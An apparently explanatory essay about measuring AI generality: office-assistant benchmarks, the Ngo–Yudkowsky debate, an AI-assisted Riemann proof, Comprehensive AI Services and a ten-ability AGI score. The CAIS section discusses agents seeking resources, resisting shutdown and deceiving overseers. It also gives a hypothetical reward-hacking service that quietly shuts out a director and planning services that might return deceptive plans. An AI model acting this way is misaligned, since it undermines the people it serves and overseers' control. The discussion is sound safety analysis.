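Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. An assistant who reads photographed receipts or seating plans needs these skills. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

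Without a calculator or other tools, people got 91% of the questions right on a single try, which is below the best models. The comparison is unfair because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right. They also gave people only one question from each family, and only once per person, so there is no human figure comparable to the 86%.

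In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision tasks and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while the order was reversed for the models.

### How errors add up

Suppose an assistant does 40 tasks in a day and has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one task makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a day without any mistakes is:

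0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The assistant would have a perfect day slightly less than half the time. Small improvements in accuracy make a large difference:

| Chance of success per task | 40 tasks without error | 200 tasks without error | Average errors in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | Almost never | 10 |
| 98% | 45% | 2% | 4 |
| 99.5% | 82% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% | 0.2 |

Real errors are often not independent. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts at ShellBench. If its attempts were independent, it would pass the same task three times in a row about 24% of the time. It actually did so 49% of the time, because some tasks were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. The same pattern appears on *Humanity's First Exam*, where GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of single tries. With independent errors, it would give 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time, but it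 did so 92% of the time.

This clustering comes mostly from repeating the same question. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. An assistant's day contains many different tasks, so the assumption of independence may be more accurate there than in a test that repeats questions.

Clustering changes when errors occur but not how many there are. At a 98% success rate per task, the assistant still makes 0.8 mistakes a day on average. If most of them come from one misunderstood rule about time zones, the executive will have many perfect weeks and then miss a whole morning of calls to Singapore. She would probably notice, and correcting the misunderstanding would prevent the next batch.

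One error can also cause others. If an assistant enters the wrong date for a conference, the flight, hotel and dinner may all be wrong. Benchmarks often exclude these knock-on errors by design. Liu and colleagues, for example, start every task with a fresh copy of the company's records so that a mistake in one task cannot affect the next. This makes scoring fair, but the scores do not include the effects of knock-on errors.

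Many mistakes do no harm if someone catches them in time. If the executive checked every result and caught nine errors in ten, the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of a day without an uncaught mistake would rise to 92%. But checking all 40 tasks would take much of the time she wanted an assistant to save. A second AI model could do the checking more cheaply, but it might miss the same errors. On one variant in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed, although they came from three competing companies.

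Fable 5 caused harmful side effects on 1.9% of WorkBench tasks. At that rate, again assuming independence, a run of 40 tasks would include at least one harmful side effect about 54% of the time. Some of these would be easy to undo, such as a meeting booked in the wrong slot, but others would be beyond repair by the time anyone checked, such as a confidential letter sent to the wrong person.

By the same arithmetic, a human assistant who got each task right 91% of the time, like the people who tried OdysseyBench, would get 40 in a row right only about 3% of the time. Offices still function because people notice mistakes, ask colleagues for help and fix them. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures in their 2025 test to agents that could not check and correct their own work. How often a system recovers from its mistakes may therefore matter more than how often it makes them, and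 scores on individual tasks show little about recovery between tasks.

### What is easy to test

In an essay, Epoch AI compares job benchmarks to searching under a streetlight. Researchers need tasks they can grade quickly and often, so they choose well-defined ones with clear endpoints, and the results are weaker evidence about the messier parts of a job. The essay's main evidence is that models matched experts on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained small.

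That evidence is weaker than it looks, because firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, as Gwern's argument about human-shaped holes suggests. Small economic effects therefore do not show that the test was misleading. The essay's own trials support its criticism better. The author regularly had to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website, a task that takes about two hours and resembles work many assistants do. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Someone who knew only the GDPval results would not have expected trouble with copying and pasting. However, the trials were informal and used the products of early 2026, and later products may do better.

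In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to the occupations and skills in the O*NET database. An AI model did the matching, and human reviewers agreed with it about 90% of the time. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but employ only 7.6% of American workers. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for 1.4% of the examples. The researchers concluded that convenience shaped the choice of tasks more than employment or economic value did.

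Benchmarks cover office work better than most fields, so the bigger gap for assistant work is in the skills they test. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and include very little interaction with other people, which is a large part of an assistant's job. Agents tended to struggle on the few tasks that did involve coordinating with people, even when the tasks were simple.

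Office politics is hard to test because there is often no answer key. Every WorkBench task has one correct final state, but two excellent assistants might write quite different messages to put off an investor without offending him. Human judges could judge the message, as they judge work for the Remote Labor Index, but it succeeds only if the investor still takes the chief executive's calls months later. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that takes time to evaluate from the index, and most test designers would have to do the same.

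*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers a result from responsibility that continues as events unfold. Booking a restaurant for the board is the first kind. Looking after the dinner is the second, since one director may drop out on Tuesday and another may mention a nut allergy on Thursday, while the assistant is busy with something else. All the tests described here cover only the first kind. OdysseyBench comes closest to the second, but its five days of conversation end before the agent starts work.

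These omissions probably make agents look better than they are, because tasks that are easy to mark are also easier to train on. Epoch AI gives this as one reason why AI has improved faster at mathematics than at writing, where good work is harder to define. If developers train on the same kinds of task that researchers test, agents will be strongest on those tasks, but this does not show that they fail at everything else. Tests can also make AI look worse than it is. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

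### From a score to generality

A high score is better evidence of generality when the tasks are more varied and the system has had less chance to prepare for them. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many general human cognitive skills, and could therefore take on new jobs as they appeared. Overfitting means learning the particular tasks in a test instead of the skill behind them. The argument depends mostly on that condition, because a system trained separately for each of the 23 kinds of work could score well and still be unable to do a 24th.

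One way to check for generality is to see whether success on one test carries over to another. WorkBench and ShellBench both involve everyday requests about messages, schedules and files. Fable 5 completed 98% of WorkBench in June, but its successor, Fable 5.2, passed only 62% of attempts at ShellBench in December. Stricter marking accounts for some of the difference, and ShellBench's tasks may be harder. Even so, a prediction of the second score based on the first would have been far too high.

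A low score is not good evidence against generality either. Most people would fail most of the Remote Labor Index, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The reason a system fails matters more. A person who can't animate a logo has usually never learned how, but an agent that invents footnotes while copying an article has failed at a task that needs no special training.

A perfect score on the example assistant's five duties would only confirm its stated profile. Testing it on an unfamiliar sixth duty would reveal more, especially if an experienced human assistant attempted the same duty under the same conditions. But that test would be hard to reuse as a benchmark, because the duty would no longer be unfamiliar after the first attempt.

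## Game players, theorem provers and bundles of narrow services

Game-playing programs are far more uneven across skills than the example assistant. The best of them play better than any person ever has, but they can do nothing else. A program can therefore excel at something people find very hard without having a broad range of skills.

### What chess and Go programs compute

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, took a chess position and returned a move. It listed the legal moves, the possible replies to each, the replies to those, and so on for several turns, at up to 200 million positions a second. Where it stopped, a formula scored the position by such things as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the kings. Deep Blue then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose whatever was best for itself. If V(p) is the value of position p to the player about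 to move, the rule is:

V(p) = the largest value of −V(p after m), over all legal moves m

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Suppose that taking a knight, worth 3 points, lets the opponent take a queen, worth 9. That line scores 3 − 9 = −6, so the program chooses a quiet move that scores 0 instead.

Go has many more legal moves, and nobody could write a good scoring formula for it. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, learned its judgement instead. One neural network looked at the board and gave each point a probability that a strong player would move there. Another estimated the chance of winning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on records of human games and then on games against itself. When it searched ahead, it kept following the move with the highest total of two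 terms, which in simplified form are:

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the lines the program has explored through that move, P is the first network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the program has tried it, and c is a constant. The program explores a plausible untried move early, then explores it less unless the results are good.

Neither program could begin a letter to an investor whose meeting has to move for the third time. Both need a list of legal moves, rules that determine what each move leads to, and a final result that nobody disputes. A letter can continue with almost any sentence, its effect depends on the investor's mood, and the result may not be clear for months. AlphaGo's networks have learned a great deal, but only about patterns of stones, and they can choose only a point on the board.

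The training method is more general than the systems it produces. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed a separately trained network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

### What Ngo and Yudkowsky expected in 2021

In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote up his side of a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects AGI to kill everyone unless people first solve very hard problems in controlling it. Ngo noted that people had once thought of chess as the height of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it was useless for almost everything else. He saw the same pattern in Go, StarCraft and predicting the shapes of proteins. He expected it to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds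 of science. If he was right, AI could replace executive assistants without being AGI.

Ngo thought Yudkowsky would disagree, but Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, before the catastrophe he expected. He was not so fine with an AI designing microscopic machines for factories built by proteins. He considered this design work a different order of problem, and thought it was no coincidence that only the machines offered a path to great power over the world.

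Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed more about how a system gets from patterns to understanding. Yudkowsky had described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo saw a continuum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start representing them abstractly and using some parts to infer others. For example, a program that has to predict a thousand diary entries may manage by matching them to old ones, but one that has to predict a billion will do better if it has learned that nobody can be in two cities at once.

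Yudkowsky accepted this, but said it did not follow that GPT-like systems could keep learning deeper patterns until they matched what people get from far fewer patterns. Earlier designs had trouble with deeper patterns, and this one might too.

Ngo took Yudkowsky to believe that a memoriser needs a sharp change in its underlying algorithms before it can reason reliably about new domains, such as open scientific problems. The main evidence, as Ngo understood it, was that people can do science and chimpanzees cannot. Ngo replied that human and chimpanzee brains are so similar, and diverged so recently, that a major change in the algorithms is unlikely. He attributed the difference instead to people's bigger brains, the rich culture they learn from, and small adaptations that help them learn from it, such as infants' mimicry and attention to language. He suggested that chimpanzees may have a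 fair amount of general intelligence, but that evolution did not adapt it to skills like toolmaking because they lacked the accumulated culture that would have made those skills useful. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect them to make a similar leap later.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replied that other things might produce a leap. If a mind makes fewer errors at each step, it can complete much longer chains of reasoning, with disproportionate effects on programming, management and strategy. Likewise, a small gain in an assistant's accuracy per task makes a day without mistakes much more likely. On this view, the change could look sudden, as Yudkowsky expects, even if Ngo is right that no new algorithm is needed.

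Ngo also complained that Yudkowsky had no convincing explanation of his own for the gap between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky said he was unwilling to publish his more detailed picture, because a correct list of what GPT-like systems lacked would help people build AGI. This is consistent with his belief that AGI would be fatal, but it means nobody else can check his reasons.

### Generality as all or nothing

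A forum post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, defends a stronger view, which it does not attribute to Yudkowsky. It argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The post compares this to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and a system that falls just short cannot. The post argues that people are general in a similar sense because they can model anything mathematics can describe. It adds that they can treat a mass of detail as a new object with its own rules, as when they think of a crowd of traders as a market.

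On this view, the language models of the time were not general at all. In the post's example, a user tells a model that the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word. The post suggests that the model already has a slot for variable names and puts the word there. It argues that models do everything this way, even philosophy and literary criticism, using only the ways of adapting they already have and never developing new ones.

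The comparison with Turing-completeness is weaker than it looks, because Turing-completeness doesn't measure skill. A home computer from 1985 is Turing-complete, apart from its limited memory, but it can't draft a letter until somebody writes the program. An executive who needs a reply by noon needs a system that can already write one.

The post also concedes that a "weak AGI" might behave almost exactly like a system without general intelligence, because its general reasoning might have few resources and rarely control what it does. So even if generality is all or nothing, it might be impossible to tell whether the example assistant has it by watching it work. The post does make one testable prediction, which is that a system without general intelligence will be useless for real intellectual progress.

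### The mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where a particular function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from one easily described set. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files passed.

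The proof was joint work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter announcing it. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with the several hundred results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

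These results bear on Ngo's prediction differently depending on what else each system can do. A system that only proved theorems would be narrow, like AlphaGo.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write computer programs. A scoring rule ranks what the programs produce, and the best programs go back to the model for improvement. The language model may have broad abilities, but the system only works on problems whose solutions can be scored. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short for the other 8.

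The internal OpenAI model that settled a 1946 conjecture in May 2026 was a general-purpose reasoning model, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) identifies it as Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By July 2026, people using Fable, the Anthropic model that did best on WorkBench, had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map.

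Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. The same model runs OpenAI's Dots, and its record on office work is mixed. Unlike AlphaGo, which could not do any part of an assistant's job, GPT-6 Astra can do much of it, though it does some parts badly.

The model behind the Riemann proof is harder to classify. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes it as one of Anthropic's unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an "unreleased research version of Claude" had failed to prove the hypothesis in August but improved a related result. Neither description makes clear whether Anthropic had specialised the model for mathematics. If it had, the proof would reveal less about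 general-purpose systems than GPT-6 Astra's results do.

| Result | System | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Improved answers to 23 of 67 problems | AlphaEvolve | Only in part: a language model inside a search that needs a score |
| Unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Yes |
| Jacobian conjecture | Fable | Yes |
| Progress on problems in several fields | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased Claude model, guided by Alpöge | Unclear |

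### Whether the record favours either man

The Riemann proof doesn't favor Ngo's view over Yudkowsky's, because both allowed for it in 2021. Ngo's list of predictions was longer, but only some of them have come true. As he expected, AI has become superhuman at some kinds of mathematics while still failing at simple office tasks. But there is no good evidence yet that it has taken over even the assistant's job, let alone many white-collar jobs.

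The algorithms are a better test. If a memoriser needs a sharp change before it can reason about open scientific problems, either that change has happened since 2021 or mathematics does not count as a new domain. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude might therefore have been rearranging what it already knew, though people also make discoveries by joining ideas from separate fields. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said on Patel's podcast that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas.

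The proof also came in stages. Claude failed in August but improved a related result, OpenAI announced a relevant advance in October, and the full proof followed in November. This fits Ngo's continuum better than a single jump, although progress was very fast. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. The week before the proof, forecasters expected one around 2035. Their surprise is weak evidence for a sharp change in the algorithms, since steady progress can surprise people too.

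Yudkowsky regards the proof as a serious warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Calling the proof a warning is consistent with what he wrote in 2021, because a warning has to come before the danger.

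Snider (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, arguing that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, and that there was no "sharp left turn", where a system's abilities suddenly spread to new domains but its good behaviour does not. Snider points out that people can now leave Claude working unsupervised for weeks. A reader fairly asked how research on that scale differed from real-world autonomy. The missing left turn is also weaker evidence than Snider suggests. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that his firm prediction was about AI well above the level of the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann, and that he was less sure about anything lower, so a system that is brilliant at proofs but unreliable at office work does not test that prediction.

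The record therefore slightly favours Ngo's view of how general ability develops, and does not test Yudkowsky's main fear. It is stronger evidence against the view that generality is all or nothing. If these models lack general intelligence, then systems without it can make intellectual progress of the highest order, which *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rules out, and generality matters much less than the post claims. If they have it, then general intelligence does not guarantee a competent assistant, because a system that has it can still draw up an evening's plan that does not properly account for collecting a child from school.

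Yudkowsky's phrase about testing fits Epoch AI's point that tasks which are easy to mark are also easier to train on. A computer can confirm both a win at Go and a valid Lean proof. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding involves a guest list, a budget, suppliers who cancel and conflicts among guests, much like planning the offsite meetings that executive assistants organise.

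Mowshowitz describes a smaller failure of the same kind. Somebody asked Claude how likely it was that an effort like Alpöge's would prove the hypothesis within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05%, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was failing to consider that the person might be asking because this had already happened. Human forecasters had also been far too pessimistic, but an assistant needs to notice why someone is asking. If a chief executive casually asks how long it takes to book a flight to Boston, for example, a good assistant checks whether something has gone wrong there.

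### Comprehensive AI Services

General ability might also come from many narrow systems working together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Rohin Shah's summary of the report defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service can still need wide knowledge. For example, a superhuman translation service would have to understand a good deal of engineering, history and science, but its job would end when it returned the translated text.

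Some tasks will have no service at first. Drexler's answer is that creating a service is itself a task, so a service can do it, either by training a new system or by combining existing ones. The collection can then do anything that a general agent could, and Drexler expected it to reach that point before anyone built such an agent. He also thought that a single agent would not be competitive. Engineers build racing cars for speed and buses for passengers, and see little point in combining the two.

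Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would probably come first, but expected a single agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In image recognition and language, training one system on a whole problem had worked better than assembling a system from designed parts. Developments since then fit Shah's expectation better than Drexler's. Dots runs on one general-purpose model rather than separate specialists in mail, diaries and mathematics, though it uses ordinary narrow software to search for flights or change a calendar. In their use of such software, today's personal agents resemble Drexler's collection of services with a general-purpose model in the middle.

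### The example assistant built from services

Suppose that the example assistant were three separate services for mail, diary and travel. On Tuesday a director writes that his flight from Zurich has been cancelled, that he can't make lunch on Thursday, and that his wife is in hospital. The mail service sends the first point to the travel service and the second to the diary service. It has nowhere to send the news about his wife, which affects the tone of the reply, whether to suggest another lunch at all, and whether he is the right person to send to Singapore next month. A human assistant would read the news once and remember it when doing all three jobs.

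Something therefore has to decide which services need to know what. Fixed rules could do this for a small bundle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With n services, the number of ways to involve two or more of them is:

2ⁿ − n − 1

This gives 4 combinations for three services and 26 for the example assistant's five duties. A service for each of the 23 tasks that O*NET OnLine lists for executive assistants would give more than eight million. Most would never come up, but nobody could predict which ones would.

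The coordinator needs breadth but not much depth. It has to understand any message well enough to see what the message affects, but it can be worse than the travel service at finding flights and worse than the mail service at writing letters. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, argued that a general-purpose reasoner could replace many of the narrow services around it, so a world with one would already have moved past CAIS. For the example assistant, this would mean a coordinator good enough to run the bundle could do most of the work itself.

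Shah answered that a system can break a complex problem into smaller questions, and break those down again, until each is simple enough for a limited system to answer. This would work well for a conference, which divides into a venue, speakers, flights and meals, but less well for the investor whose meeting has moved three times. The hard part is recognizing that he needs an apology more than a new date, and somebody has to do that before the problem can be broken into smaller questions.

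Whether the whole collection counts as general intelligence depends partly on what people mean by AGI. Ngo, commenting on Drexler's report, worried that it replaced one fuzzy concept, AGI, with another, "service", which might stop making sense for much more powerful AI. Dai thought AGI was the clearer idea. He took it to mean something like an agent that chooses whatever it expects to serve its preferences best, whereas "service" could cover anything from an image classifier to a strategic planner. Ngo replied that an AGI might choose this way, but that the definition should not require it. He preferred to define AGI by the tasks a system can do, which would make a complete set of services AGI. Drexler reportedly called CAIS a form of AGI, though not an agent-like one.

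Ngo's approach suits an employer better, because an executive who receives good letters and sensible bookings has no reason to care how many systems produced them. Under this approach, though, doing their three jobs is not enough to make the three services general. Without a way to create new services, they are a version of MIRI's Kludge AI, a hypothetical bundle of narrow programs that nobody would call general. If the executive asks them to organise an office move, they need a service that can build a fourth. If building it takes a thousand example moves and two months of training, it will be ready too late. Even a collection that can eventually do anything may be less general, in practice, than an assistant who can start ringing removal firms that afternoon.

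Whether a collection of services counts as one intelligence also depends on how well they coordinate. The 358 freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index could together do every project in it, but nobody thinks of them as one general intelligence, because they couldn't draw on each other's knowledge. If three services share everything they learn and act on it together, there is little reason to treat them differently from one system with three parts.

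### Whether a bundle is safer than a single planner

People usually worry that a single agent with long-term goals will try to gain resources, avoid being switched off and deceive people who might interfere, because these steps are useful whatever its goals are. Drexler argued that a service has no reason to take them, because its task ends too soon for them to help. A travel service that stops once it has booked a flight gains nothing by resisting a shutdown next month. A bundle would also be easier to monitor, because its services would exchange information through defined channels. An executive could see that the mail service had sent the diary service a request to cancel a lunch, even if she could not see why.

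Shah was not fully convinced. He pointed out that the argument does not cover a system that learns or plans while in use, or one that can use an external memory. The example assistant's notes are an external memory. If its three services read and update a shared file every day, the file connects their short tasks over years. Suppose the developer rewards the mail service for reducing complaints. It might record in the file that complaints fall whenever one critical director gets slow replies, and the diary service might then start to give him late appointments. This could shut him out even though nobody planned it and no single booking looked wrong.

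Planning can be a service too. Dai asked what would stop a bounded planning service, asked for a plan to cure cancer, from returning one that involved deceiving people or even killing everyone. The plan could be dangerous even if the service finished its work on time. Shah replied that this seemed easier to deal with, because people could read the plan and could ask for one that followed the spirit of the request, but he admitted that he could not really say why. Dai worried that somebody in a hurry would remove the human reader and send the plans straight to other machines. The same could easily happen on a small scale in an office, where an executive who approves every booking in the first month may well let the services confirm them automatically by the third.

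Ngo had suggested that it was worth trying to make bounded, modular AI more competitive. Dai objected that the services most useful for reducing risk, such as judging how disruptive a new technology will be, seem to need general reasoning, while many dangerous ones need only narrow technical skill and might therefore arrive first. Ngo called this a good point and withdrew his conclusion, saying he had not analysed it deeply enough.

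## The ten-ability score and how it treats a weak ability

Psychologists usually measure a person's general intelligence by combining the results of many short tests, each aimed at a different ability, rather than by watching the person do one job. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) applies this method to AI. Its lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests.

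The paper measures an AI against the abilities of a well-educated adult, so whether the AI has taken anyone's job doesn't affect its score. The paper's example is the iPhone, which can earn billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The example assistant therefore gets no credit for replacing human assistants.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on about a century of studies in which researchers gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at other spatial puzzles, so the theory groups these skills under visual processing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with general intelligence at the top,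 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

*A Definition of AGI* leaves out six of the broad abilities, mostly ones involving smell, touch and movement, and rearranges the others into ten. Each is worth up to 10 points, and an AI needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
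| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
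| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The test of on-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives four points for induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern. Deduction and understanding what other people know are worth two points each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. In the planning question, a traveller has 14 days and needs to spend four in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. She must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights run only between London and the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days must count towards both the city she leaves and the city she reaches. The answer is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London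 on day 7 and fly to Bucharest on day 10.

An executive assistant solves problems like this all the time, and GPT-5 got the point for planning. It got none for adaptation, which the paper tests with a card-sorting game. The player must work out the rule using only feedback on whether each card is in the right place. The game is closer to the unfamiliar sixth duty, where nobody has explained what a good result looks like.

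The paper gives examples of each kind of question instead of a fixed set, so examiners can use better tests as they appear and reword questions that a model may have seen in training. The definition should therefore last longer than most benchmarks, but two examiners may give the same system different scores.

Nobody seems to have published a full score for any model after GPT-5. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and Jolakoski and colleagues also relied on GPT-5's scores. Some of the ten scores would certainly be higher now. *A Definition of AGI* counts ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, under on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 got about 10% on ARC-AGI-2 at its high setting, while ARC Prize, which runs the tests, listed GPT-6 at 95% in September 2026. On a test of spatial working memory in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation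 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro got full or nearly full marks, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 got about a quarter. Vision is probably still a weakness, since it caused most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*.

Khoja and Hiscott judged in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that ordinary research and engineering would close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that some public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the essay saying that newer models had made him more confident.

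### Strengths that cover for weaknesses

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, yet people could still use it on long projects. *A Definition of AGI* attributes this to "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. The main example is using the context window, the text a model can take in at once, in place of stored memories. A programmer can put a whole project into the window every morning, and the model will seem to remember it even though it learned nothing the day before. According to the paper, this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

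Another contortion is to let a model look facts up. This hides that the model tends to make things up when it relies on what it learned in training, and that it keeps no growing record of its own experience.

The example assistant's notes are also a contortion, because they use its excellent reading and writing to make up for a memory score of 0.10. An executive might well ask several of the paper's memory questions. One is to recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, which the assistant could easily find in its file. Another is to format a balance sheet to match the new standard discussed this week. The assistant could do that if it had written the standard down, but it might fail if the finance director had explained it by pointing at three old balance sheets and saying which one looked right.

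The assistant's score therefore depends on whether the examiner lets it use its notes. If notes raised its memory score from 0.10 to 0.70, its average would rise from 0.80 to 0.86.

Allowing this would go against the paper's aim of measuring the underlying abilities, and the paper describes contortions as a "brittle illusion of general capability". But it does accept some additions. For long-term memory, it suggests a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, as it gains experience. The distinction seems to be whether experience changes the system itself. A human assistant also keeps a notebook, but after a year with the same executive she rarely needs to look up how he likes to travel.

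This distinction is sensible, but an examiner cannot apply it with the test questions alone. If she sees only a correct address, she cannot tell whether the system remembered it or looked it up. To find out, she would have to remove the system's notes or ask for something that is hard to write down, such as a reply in the tone the executive has come to prefer with one difficult client.

Such choices can change a score a great deal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% when software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Relying on the lower score seems unfair, a bit like judging a chess player who is made to forget his plan after every move. However, keeping a plan during a game is different from remembering last month's meetings,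 so this result does not show that the assistant's notes should count as memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the treatment of memory, the weights and the rule for combining scores among the choices that the ten-ability framework leaves to the examiner.

### Means that punish a weak ability

The rule for combining scores is the subject of the most direct reply to the paper. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average allows compensation, so that a system with no memory at all could still score 90%. Fourati replaces the average with a generalised mean:

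M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how much strong abilities can compensate for weak ones. To calculate M_p, we raise each score to the power p, average the results, and take the pth root. When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average.

Lowering p gives low scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Halving any one score lowers the geometric mean by about 7%, whether the ability is writing at 0.95 or memory at 0.10. Under the ordinary average, halving the assistant's writing score lowers the result more than nine times as much as halving its memory score.

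When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which averages the values of 1/s and then inverts the result. The assistant's memory adds 1/0.10 = 10 to the sum, more than its eight strong abilities combined, which add about 8.4. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a second system scores 0.80 on all ten abilities. Its ordinary average is the same as the example assistant's, but every lower value of p separates them:

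| Rule | 0.80 on every ability | Example assistant | GPT-5, from Fourati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
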